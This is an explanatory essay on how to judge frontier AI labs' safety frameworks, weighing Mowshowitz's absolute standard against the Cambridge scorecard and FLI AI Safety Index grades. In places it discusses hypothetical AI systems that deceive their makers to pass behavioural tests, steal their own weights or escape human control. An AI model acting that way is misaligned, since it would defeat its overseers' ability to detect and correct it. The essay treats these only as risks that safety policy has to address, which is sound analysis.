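# "Reality does not grade on a curve": judging AI lab safety plans by an absolute standard

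## What does "Reality does not grade on a curve" mean, and where was it said?

"Reality does not grade on a curve" is a remark that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz made in November 2023 about the safety plans of the companies building the most capable AI systems. A teacher who grades on a curve marks pupils against one another, so the best paper gets an A even if half its answers are wrong. Mowshowitz claims that the best available plan for handling dangerous AI may still fail. If a company builds a system able to escape human control, the outcome depends on whether that company's precautions hold, regardless of how they compare with other companies' precautions.

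The safety plans come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab's safety framework is its published set of rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and for how it will respond if it finds them. The best-known type is the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, where "scaling" means training ever more capable models, mostly by using more computing power. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. That same month, METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, described the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It defines an RSP by the level of capability a developer is prepared to handle safely with its current protections, and by the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling until those protections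 improve. *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post written about a year later, says the scheme is appealing because people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still agree on how to respond to them.

Anthropic's version sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that labs use for dangerous germs. If a model proves more dangerous in testing, it moves up a level, and Anthropic must have stronger safeguards in place before training it further or releasing it. In 2023 Anthropic put its existing models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would really help someone trying to cause a catastrophe, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to do so by the time it reached ASL-3.

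A reader can judge such a document in at least three ways. Relative grading compares the plan with other companies' plans, and this is the curve. Checklist grading counts how many items on a fixed list the plan meets. Under a sufficiency standard, the plan passes only if it would bring the risk of catastrophe below an acceptable level. A plan can rank first among its rivals and meet most of a list but still fail the sufficiency standard, because the danger may come from an item it missed or from something that nobody put on the list. METR called RSPs a first step that concerned labs could take by themselves, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

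### The summit and the scorecard

The occasion for the remark was the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at the start of November 2023. Beforehand, the government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, including capability scaling, the security of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy) and labels for AI-generated material. Seven companies answered: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) published the answers on 27 October without grading them. On the same day, the government released a guide listing 42 practices that such companies might follow.

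The grades came from a group of 15 researchers in AI safety, regulation and forecasting. In a rapid review published on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) at Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six of the seven policies, all but Inflection's, with the 42 practices. A policy earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it maybe met and 0 for each it failed, so the maximum was 84. At least two people checked each score. The group then converted the totals to letter grades. An A required at least 90%, a B 80%, a C 70%, a D 60% and an E 50%, and any lower score was an F.

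| Company | Score | Points of 84 (approx.) | Letter | Main weakness the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | No scaling policy published yet |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Pointed to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Scaling policy not yet published |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Reporting and information sharing |
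| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security of weights, prevention of misuse |

The points column follows from the percentages, since 69 divided by 84 is 0.821. The scores in the middle of the table are close. OpenAI trailed Microsoft and Google DeepMind by about one point, which is the difference between "maybe" and "meets" on a single practice.

Scoring 82% of the points also doesn't mean meeting 82% of the practices. If Anthropic clearly met *f* practices and maybe met *m*, then 2*f* + *m* = 69, while *f* + *m* cannot exceed 42. Anthropic could therefore have clearly met as few as 27 practices (64%), with the other 15 in doubt, or as many as 34 (81%), with one in doubt and seven failed.

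The researchers scored the six companies against a fixed list, not on a literal curve, and none got an A. All six lost points where they all fell short, such as on inviting outsiders to examine their training data and on preparing to withdraw a model rapidly in the worst cases of misuse. A true curve would have hidden those shared failures because it grades each company only relative to the others.

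### Mowshowitz's objection

Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, first used the line in *On the UK Summit* (2023), his review of the whole event. He interpreted the scores as the result of grading on a curve, one answer at a time, and wrote, "Reality does not grade on a curve." He later repeated the passage in a longer post about the companies' policies and added, "Nor is one question at a time the best method."

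In the longer post, Mowshowitz introduces the scores as the UK's own grades, apparently by mistake. The government issued no grades, and his complaint that the scores underrate OpenAI fits the researchers' table, where OpenAI comes fourth. He later refers to "the CFI reviewers", and a commenter discusses marks out of two, the scale Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues used.

He agreed with most of the ranking, except that he thought OpenAI clearly had the second-best policies, by a substantial margin. So he was grading the labs relative to each other himself, and found it informative. He objected to treating a high rank or a high percentage as a sign that a lab's plan would work.

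The scorecard used a fixed list, so "curve" describes its flaw only loosely. A better criticism is that neither the list nor the marking measured whether companies were doing enough. One commenter, who also thought the scores were inflated, pointed out that every company received 2 out of 2 for doing safety research, although the commenter estimated that some were more than a hundred times better at it than others. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues had also noted that all six companies met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and suggested that the government had perhaps worded this item too broadly or vaguely. A full mark showed that a company did some safety research, but not whether the research was good or would be done in time.

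Another problem with adding up individual answers is that a point gained anywhere offsets a point lost anywhere else. A company loses two points whether it fails on a practice for securing its weights or on one for labelling AI-generated images, but good labels would not make up for the theft of a dangerous model's weights. Mowshowitz preferred to read each policy as a whole and ask what it would make the company do.

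Read that way, Anthropic's RSP stood apart. He called it "a real document with words intended to have meaning", and gave Anthropic credit for commitments that required sacrifice, such as arranging its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. He still found it deficient. The policy only promised to define ASL-4 later, and it would let Anthropic train any model, however dangerous, so long as it kept the weights secure and did not release the model. It also relied on testing at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, which works only if dangerous abilities arrive gradually enough for the tests to catch them, and he did not think that was safe to assume. He concluded that the RSP would be a strong first step if Anthropic renamed it a deployment policy and was clear in public that much more was needed.

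The others did worse. OpenAI had been cautious in the past, spending over six months evaluating and fine-tuning GPT-4, but its submission contained no numbers and committed it to nothing. DeepMind's was better than no document. He liked its plan to watch for unexpectedly strong performance during training, but it contained nothing binding and dealt only with misuse by people. Microsoft left the matter to OpenAI, Amazon offered generic corporate language, and Inflection's submission had no content. Meta, which publishes the weights of its models, would not even promise to withhold the weights of a sufficiently capable model. He concluded that the promises were "ultimately all cheap talk" until they became enforceable.

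He used the phrase once more in the longer post, arguably more clearly. Anthropic's security goal for ASL-3 was that a state should be unable to steal the weights "without significant expense". Mowshowitz replied that a state might well think the expense justified. He granted that Anthropic was "trying for real" against outside attackers, but said he would ideally raise the stakes and "mutter about reality not grading on curves". He mentions no rival company there. He judges the security by what a thief would be willing to spend, a standard that would be the same if Anthropic were the only AI company.

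The same concern explains Mowshowitz's seemingly minor objections to METR's definition of an RSP. Oliver Habryka objected that the term "responsible scaling" takes for granted that a company can scale responsibly. Mowshowitz agreed with him that the definition should refer to what a developer *claims* it is prepared to handle. He also wanted probabilities in place of words like "unlikely", so that readers could see how many nines of reliability a developer was promising.

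The researchers wanted to give companies a reason to make commitments and disclose more, to find weak spots, and to encourage a "race to the top", not to measure sufficiency. They concluded that every company needed to do more and that regulation was necessary. A fixed list with public scores is a sensible tool for those purposes, but a reader would be wrong to take "82%" to mean that the company is 82% of the way to safe.

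### Soares's row of Fs, and Yudkowsky

Nate Soares reviewed the same policies just before the summit and judged them both against one another and by whether they were sufficient. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that smarter-than-human AI would probably destroy humanity if anyone built it with present methods. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he found that none of the policies was "close to adequate" but that some were "importantly better than others". He ranked Anthropic first, with OpenAI close behind. DeepMind and Microsoft followed after a wide gap, then Amazon well below them, and Meta last. In a footnote, he said he would give every company an F, though some would get "a much higher F grade than others".

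The footnote accepts the ranking of the labs but denies that ranking high amounts to passing, which is close to what Mowshowitz was saying. But Soares's standard is much harsher. He held that no responsible scaling of frontier AI was possible at the time, because any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable risk, and he wanted an indefinite halt. On that view a lab cannot pass by writing a better RSP, because he objects to the scaling that the RSP governs. Mowshowitz thought that a real RSP "with teeth", adopted by all the labs that matter and leading to pauses when they were clearly needed, would be great. Two people can thus both refuse to grade on a curve and still disagree about whether any safety framework could pass, which depends on how dangerous the technology is and what precautions can achieve.

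Soares's colleague Matthew Gray read the answers more closely and had doubts about grading them at all. Gray rated OpenAI level with Anthropic, and persuaded Soares to move DeepMind above Microsoft, partly because DeepMind's answer mentioned the danger of bioweapons while Microsoft's never mentioned catastrophes. But Gray found little to evaluate unless a company resisted what it was asked to do or said something plainly foolish. For example, one company offered at most $15,000 to people who report security flaws and another offered up to $20,000, but it was unclear whether the difference mattered. Gray thought a meaningful assessment would also have to consider the companies' track records and other statements. Soares wanted independent actuaries to estimate the risk from each lab, since what matters is how the companies behave and the consequences. MIRI's review also noted that the Cambridge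 group's reviewers had assessed whether the policies satisfied the government's requests, not whether the policies were good.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, is the best-known advocate of this kind of absolute judgement. The idea is certainly his, but a search of his own writing did not find the phrase. The nearest statement is in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which he signed with Soares and others. *The Problem* judges all attempts to build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding or methods together, without ranking them, and argues that "the expected outcome is human extinction".

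Yudkowsky has nonetheless given credit for partial steps. After OpenAI published its plan for aligning AI (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, wrote up a point that Yudkowsky wanted to broadcast. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI, but they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to state it and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. A written plan is useful even when it is bad, because critics can point out its faults.

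Mowshowitz returned to the idea, in different words, in a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. The host asked which lab would do the best job of safely developing superhuman AI within a couple of years. Mowshowitz picked Anthropic because he expected it to be much more responsible than the others about being first to deploy. But he thought the odds would be very much against humanity whichever lab did it, and that without large, unexpected breakthroughs, none of them would be ready in that time to do it in a way he could be at all comfortable with.

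## Why would survival depend on an absolute standard, and what would it be?

The case for judging AI safety plans by an absolute standard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe depends on that system and the precautions around it, not on how good other companies' plans are.
2. Some failures are final, so nobody could learn from them and try again.
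3. Making such a system safe may be harder than any current plan allows for.
4. So a plan that ranks first among its rivals may still be inadequate.

The conclusion is modest. To show that every current plan would fail, a critic would also have to show how hard the problem is. The conclusion does not depend on the premise about final failures, but that premise explains why inadequacy matters so much. If people could recover from any failure, they could start with the best of several poor plans and improve it after each accident, as engineers have done with most technologies.

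Hardly anyone disputes that a bad plan gets no safer when a rival's is worse, but survival also depends on what rivals build. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that a company can't protect the world just by building a weak, harmless system, because a less careful company might build a lethal one six months later. He pointed out that a sponge is harmless too, but building one doesn't stop anybody else from building something lethal. One lab's precautions could therefore be adequate for its own system without being enough for survival.

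The premise that failure would be final rests on Yudkowsky's claim that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if its goals were wrong. He thinks this is possible in principle. He wrote that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But they haven't had the century of trial and error needed to write that textbook.

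Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that people have to succeed on the first critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects people to learn a lot. Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems can provide plenty of information, but he worries that some problems won't appear in them, such as an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive its makers. If deception of this kind is about average in how early it appears, he reasoned, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will show up later still. The two men disagree about how many lessons from weak systems will carry over to strong ones, and tests on weak systems can't fully settle that.

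The difficulty of alignment is the most disputed point, and Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* treats it as unknown. The company wants its research to cover scenarios ranging from easy to extremely difficult. Chris Olah, a researcher there, drew the range of opinion as a scale that runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, an open problem in mathematics. His colleague Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that Apollo-level difficulty is still very possible and that there is little evidence to rule it out. He thinks that if developers only have to train away bad behaviour they can detect, the problem is at the steam-engine level and they can solve it. One critic replied that even building a steam engine is hard if the first attempt has to work. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot's steam-powered vehicle, built in 1769,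 had no brakes and allegedly crashed into a wall.

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) makes the scale more concrete by describing which techniques would be enough at each level. At level 2, developers can make a powerful AI safe by training it on human feedback. By level 6, they also need tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, because a deceptive model would pass any test of its behaviour. At level 8, dangerous behaviour emerges too suddenly for experiments to help, so researchers would have to understand it in advance from theory. Level 10 means alignment is impossible. Martin placed the methods that companies were applying to leading models in 2023 between levels 2 and 3. A company that had perfected the level 3 techniques would have led the field at the time, but its methods would be enough only if the true difficulty was 3 or less.

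### How safe is safe enough?

Yudkowsky's pass mark is lower than his reputation suggests. In 2022 he wrote that he would accept any method of using a powerful AI for some decisive task if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. An AI project with a one-in-three chance of killing a billion people would therefore pass, though no regulator would license a power station with those odds. In a 2023 essay for TIME, he described the goal as "not perfect safety, safety in the sense of 'not killing literally everyone'", and thought that reaching it could easily take 30 years. His verdicts on the labs are harsh because he thinks the problem is so difficult.

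Mowshowitz sets a much higher pass mark. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic called ASL-3 models unlikely to be able to survive on their own in the real world, or to get past even simple security measures to steal their own weights. Mowshowitz wanted a probability in place of "unlikely". He hoped for at least 99.9% reliability at each step, with 99% as the bare minimum.

He asked for so many nines because small risks add up when a plan needs every step to work. A plan might have five steps: tests reveal the danger, staff report it, managers halt the training, the weights stay secure and the model stays contained. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the rest, the plan succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 99% each, it succeeds 95.1% of the time, and at 99.9% each, 99.5%.

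The steps in a real plan probably aren't independent. If five steps each work 90% of the time, all five could succeed as often as 90% of the time, if they always fail together, or as rarely as 50%, if their failures never overlap. It also matters whether the plan needs every step to work or only one. If any one of the five were enough to prevent disaster, and they failed independently, the plan would fail only once in 100,000 attempts. But independence is a lot to assume against an intelligent adversary, since a capable AI might find one trick that defeats all five.

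Few published estimates meet Mowshowitz's standard. Christiano thought the probability that Anthropic's tests for ASL-3 would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe was "well over 90%", which means at least one nine but not necessarily two. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher David Dalrymple found current models more aligned than he had anticipated, but still put the lower end of his range for existential risk from AI at 5%. A plan with five independent steps, each 99% likely to succeed, would have about the same risk of failure. Jan Leike of Anthropic told the same publication that alignment research was still "on easy mode", because the models weren't really superhuman yet.

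### An absolute scale for AI projects

The probability of catastrophe is hard to measure, so one might ask instead what a project would need to succeed. Yudkowsky tried to list these requirements in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in November 2017, for a researcher who had asked what a good project would look like. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) His main grades were token, improving, adequate and excellent, although he said he tended to divide things sharply into "not adequate" and "adequate".

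| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in control opposes the very idea of aligning AI | The whole board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Staff can keep some findings secret | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building | Major governments can't steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort |
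| Common good commitment | Leaders make vague promises to share the benefits | Leaders commit to humanity's long-term good, and first of all to not destroying it |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AIs don't automatically obey | A technical lead able to invent deep new safety measures has almost unlimited authority |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A two-year lead over everyone else |

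A good project needs all six. Excellent security would not make up for a board that wanted to give the system away, although it could have in the Cambridge scorecard's totals. Grades also don't average out when projects merge. If a project graded adequate on secrecy joins one graded only improving, Yudkowsky grades the combined project as improving, because leaks from one half expose the other.

He also used the scale to compare companies. In 2017 he thought OpenAI was further behind than DeepMind on several dimensions but was doing significantly better safety research. He thought neither was "out of the basement" on alignment mindset. Like Soares in 2023, he ranked the labs but found all of them inadequate.

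The scale isn't entirely absolute. It includes a two-year lead over rivals, which a lab could lose without changing anything about its own work. Yudkowsky included the lead because caution takes time. In his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a security expert named Coral estimates that building a novel system securely takes at least two years longer than building it carelessly, or 50% longer if that is less. A lab without a lead would have to skip the extra work or lose the race. So rivals' plans affect whether a lab has time to be careful, though they don't change how much care its system needs.

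Alignment mindset has a different weakness, which is that outsiders can't easily check for it. Yudkowsky thought that people with only ordinary caution might be unable to recognise the deeper kind, and that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares to get it right. A regulator could hardly use such a test. Security is easier to inspect, and the gap between the labs and his standard may be smaller there. Anthropic's 2023 goal that states should be unable to steal its weights "without significant expense" seems close to what he called "adequate", although he also wanted security clearances and a server room cut off from outside networks.

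### Partial credit when the pass mark is unknown

Even if a plan can only succeed or fail, a better plan can still be worth having, because nobody knows how good a plan must be to succeed. In a simple model, each plan has a strength *s* and the problem has an unknown difficulty *D*, both on an invented scale from 0 to 100. A plan works if *s* is at least *D*, so its chance of success is *F*(*s*), the probability that *D* is no greater than *s*.

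Suppose *D* is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. A plan of strength 20 works 20% of the time and a plan of strength 30 works 30% of the time. Survival is still all or nothing, but the stronger plan makes everyone's survival 10 percentage points more likely. Now suppose *D* is equally likely to lie anywhere from 80 to 100. Both plans are certain to fail, so ranking them is pointless. Strengthening a plan helps only above 80, but there it helps a lot. A plan of strength 85 succeeds 25% of the time, and one of strength 95 succeeds 75% of the time.

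Someone who is unsure which of these two pictures is right should still give partial credit. If each picture is equally likely, the two plans have a 10% and a 15% chance of success. At 90% confidence in the harder picture, those chances fall to 2% and 3%. A small improvement is worth less as confidence in the harder picture grows, but it still has some value unless a person is certain of that picture.

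So the dispute is largely about where *D* lies. Yudkowsky seems to imagine a curve that stays near zero for a long way and then climbs steeply. He wrote that practically all of the difficulty is in getting to "less than certainty" of killing everyone, and that a project that got that far could probably bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. Christiano's numbers suggest a gentler slope. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the risk at around 10% and guessed that much better preparation might cut it to 5%. He reasoned that if one extra person could achieve a thousandth of that reduction, their work would lower the risk by one in 20,000, which he considered worthwhile.

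Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has made the fullest case for partial measures. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he estimates more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field barely grows and has no surprising insights. He expects society to handle the problem badly, with leaky security and standards that companies can game. But he thinks most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from up close, and that flawed safeguards don't guarantee disaster.

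From this he concludes that people need a playbook more than a plan. A plan is for a situation in which failure is nearly certain unless several things all go right. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), he proposes four kinds of work that can each help even if the others go poorly:

- **Alignment research.** A modest advance might be enough if the first human-level systems turn out to be easy to align. A method that was cheap and worked on far more capable systems could nearly solve the problem.
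- **Standards and monitoring.** A voluntary standard with loopholes would still make careless scaling more embarrassing and costly. Governments might later copy it into law and enforce it abroad.
- **A careful lab.** A competitive company that cared more about safety could fund research and develop practices for others to copy. With a lead of several months, it could use its AI for a huge amount of safety research.
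- **Information security.** A few very good specialists could make theft slow and unreliable, and a delay of months might matter.

Karnofsky calls helping AI labs the riskiest item, since a lab can do almost unlimited harm and he knows of no foolproof way to tell whether its leaders can be trusted. He also disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic, and in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) he argues that a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might adopt. His argument depends mainly on his estimate that the odds are already well above zero, so none of this refutes it.

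Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of argument in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, an investor named Amber argues that raising a badly led project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, good advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance. But if the project started at 15%, she says, it could make a lot of sense to push for 30% or 80%. So she accepts partial credit for projects that start with a moderate chance, but not for those that start with almost none.

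Her answer works better for the drone company in the dialogue than for human survival. Improving humanity's odds from 1,000,000 to 1 to 200,000 to 1 would raise the chance of survival by about four in a million, which, with 8 billion lives at stake, would save 32,000 people in expectation. The case for giving up on such a project has to be that the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

Yudkowsky later measured progress for humanity as a whole in the same way. In 2022, when he thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving, he suggested that people try to help it "die with slightly more dignity". He defined dignity as the logarithm of the odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds is worth one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 2:98, and so gains about one bit. Raising it from 50% to 51% gains only 0.06 bits, although it saves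 as many lives in expectation. Dignity therefore measures how much people have improved the odds, which isn't the same as how much good they have done. Yudkowsky said he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, since effort changes the probability most there.

Counting in bits can also support the playbook, because bits add up. Five separate efforts that each doubled the odds would raise a 1% chance of survival to 24%, and twenty would turn million-to-one odds against survival into roughly even odds. Yudkowsky accepted the principle but expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits each, while unforeseen bad news made things worse. Karnofsky thinks people may get lucky, but Yudkowsky replies that when engineers misunderstand rocketry, the rocket is more likely to explode sooner than to fly better than planned.

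The simple model leaves out the harm a partial measure can do. Martin warns in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* that a technique too weak for the real problem can make systems more capable while hiding their faults. Mowshowitz welcomed even seriously flawed safety policies alongside efforts to do more, but thought they could do net harm if governments accepted them as a substitute for those efforts. Christiano said he too would have significant reservations about such policies if they made effective regulation harder, but he expected them to make it easier.

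### When a safer lab adds to the risk

A lab can also improve its own odds of avoiding catastrophe and still leave the world worse off, because other labs are building powerful systems too. Suppose three labs run projects with independent risks of catastrophe of 40%, 30% and 20%. Everyone survives only if all three projects avoid disaster, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 33.6%, so the total risk is 66.4%. Without the third lab, the chance of survival would be 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% and the risk 58%, so the safest of the three labs adds 8.4 percentage points of risk.

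The safest lab lowers the total risk only if it displaces the others or makes them safer. If it drove the most dangerous lab out of business, the risk from the remaining two would be 44%. If its example led the others to cut their risks from 40% to 30% and from 30% to 25%, the total would be 58%, the same as if it had never existed. It would have to improve them by more than that to lower the total. If it made them hurry instead, it would raise the total by more than its own 20% risk would alone.

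The sum depends heavily on the risks being independent. If all three labs face the same unknown difficulty *D*, and each fails when *D* exceeds the strength of its plan, then the safest lab fails only when the other two also fail. The total risk would be 40% with or without that lab. Any risk it adds comes from its own failures, such as a theft of its weights or a bad decision by its managers.

The calculation also includes only three labs. A fourth with a 40% risk would raise the combined risk from 66.4% to 79.8%. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky argues that even a handful of well-coordinated projects couldn't prevent somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone three months to two years later.

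Removing the third lab might not lower the risk to 58% either, because the other two could change their behaviour. Karnofsky told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that some rivals would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, since they would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting people who want to work at the frontier.

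## Do AI safety scorecards grade on a curve?

The best-known scorecard for frontier labs is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. No company got more than a C+ in the July 2026 edition, which the institute still listed as its latest in mid-November. The institute asks its reviewers to grade companies against fixed descriptions, not against one another, but comparison still influences some grades. The overall grade is also an average, which can hide a company's worst failing.

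Seven reviewers graded nine companies. Six of the reviewers are academics, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the seventh runs the advocacy group Encode. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, mostly from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

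The indicators fall into six categories. Each reviewer gave each company a letter grade in every category they reviewed, and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each category and then averaged the six categories to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
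|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
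| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), graded eight companies on 35 indicators in December. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, and no company scored above a D in existential safety. OpenAI's grade dropped to a C in July although its score only fell from 2.31 to 2.28, apparently because a C+ starts at 2.3 and the institute rounds scores down to the nearest letter grade.

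### What the letters mean

The existential safety category covers extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Its grade descriptions have changed since the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Grade | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophe from superintelligent AI | Comprehensive, evidence-based strategy with quantitative safeguards |
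| B | Strategy will very likely prevent catastrophe | Strong strategy, likely to prevent catastrophe |
| C | Strategy will probably prevent catastrophe | Basic strategy, with limited technical or measurable safeguards |
| D | Strategy might reduce some large risks | Weak strategy, with vague or incomplete plans |
| F | No strategy, or a useless one | No credible strategy; lacks safeguards or adds to the risk |

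The 2024 grade descriptions are close to a sufficiency standard, since they mostly depend on how likely the strategy is to work. The 2026 descriptions are mainly about how thorough the strategy is, and only the one for a B mentions its chance of success. A C used to require a strategy that would probably work, but now it requires only general preparedness. Anthropic got a D+ in both editions, but the two grades don't necessarily mean the same thing.

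The labs are far from passing on either scale. No company has scored above a D+ in existential safety in any of the four editions. Even a B in 2026 would not meet Mowshowitz's standard, because a strategy can be "likely" to work without being 99.9% reliable.

The grade descriptions for safety frameworks are closer to checklist grading. An A requires clear thresholds, precautions and governance, while a C means the framework outlines risks and precautions but lacks clear thresholds or details of governance. A lab could have clear thresholds that were too high to protect anyone. The Future of Life Institute raised this problem in December 2025, when it praised Meta's new framework for its thresholds but thought the trigger for taking precautions was too high.

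In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute also looked for numerical limits on the chance that a company's alignment or control measures would fail, much like the probabilities Mowshowitz wanted in safety frameworks. It found none at any of the nine companies.

### Where comparison gets in

One way a scorecard can grade on a curve is through its choice of indicators. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute picked indicators that showed meaningful differences between companies, and left out precautions where it had no conclusive evidence of a difference. In the reviewers' evidence sheets, it coloured some cells to mark the best and worst in class. It also considered a small bonus for the less advanced companies, because it thought the leaders should meet a higher standard, but dropped the idea for simplicity.

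The 2026 edition still concentrates on areas where the institute could find differences between companies. It doesn't assess how much they invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A good overall grade is therefore little reassurance that a company's most dangerous model is safe from theft.

Reviewers may also be more lenient with a company that does better than the rest. In July 2026 they found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which sounds like grounds for an F. According to the Future of Life Institute, these three outscored the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. This isn't necessarily grading on a curve, since those are two of the category's four indicators. The evidence included the number of safety publications since 2023, which was 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind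 and 28 for OpenAI, but publications are no substitute for a plan. Similarly, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D- for safety frameworks partly because they have dedicated safety teams, although neither has published a framework.

An absolute standard also depends on who sets it. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing measure cooperation with the institute itself: whether a company answered its survey, and whether the company endorsed its call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-source efforts like its own.

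These are reasons to doubt the exact grades, but they don't show that the labs have adequate plans. A reader who distrusts the panel can check the evidence, which the institute publishes in full.

### What an average hides

In July 2026, Meta got an F in existential safety but a D+ overall because it got higher grades in other areas, including a C- for its safety framework.

The effect is larger at the top of the table. Existential safety makes up one-sixth of the overall score, the same as information sharing. If every reviewer had given Anthropic an F in existential safety, its overall score would have fallen from 2.66 to about 2.4, which would still have been a C+ and the highest score. A reader who saw only the overall grade couldn't tell whether the leading company had a weak plan for superhuman AI or none at all.

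Averaging is reasonable for a survey of general conduct. A job applicant or business customer may want to know which company behaves better overall, and may accept worse privacy in exchange for better whistleblower protection. But for safeguards that must all work, averaging has the same flaw as the point totals in the Cambridge scorecard.

An alternative is to grade each company by its weakest category. In July 2026, existential safety was the weakest or tied for weakest at every company, so Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F. These grades would be a better warning about the risk to human survival, but they would discard a lot of information. Meta and Mistral would both get an F, although Meta has published a safety framework and Mistral hasn't.

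Weakest-link scoring can also fail a company for the wrong reason. xAI failed on current harms partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of minors. That was a very serious failure, but it is only weak evidence about whether xAI could control a superhuman system. A sensible compromise would keep the average as a measure of general conduct and set a separate pass mark for the categories on which survival depends. If the pass mark in existential safety were a B, which in 2026 was the lowest grade for a strategy "likely" to prevent catastrophe, every company would fail.

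AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, focused on extreme risks. Even the leading labs got very low marks for planning. The scorecard gave its categories different weights, which reduces the problem with averages but doesn't remove it. If planning counted for 10% of the total, a company with no plan could still score 90%.

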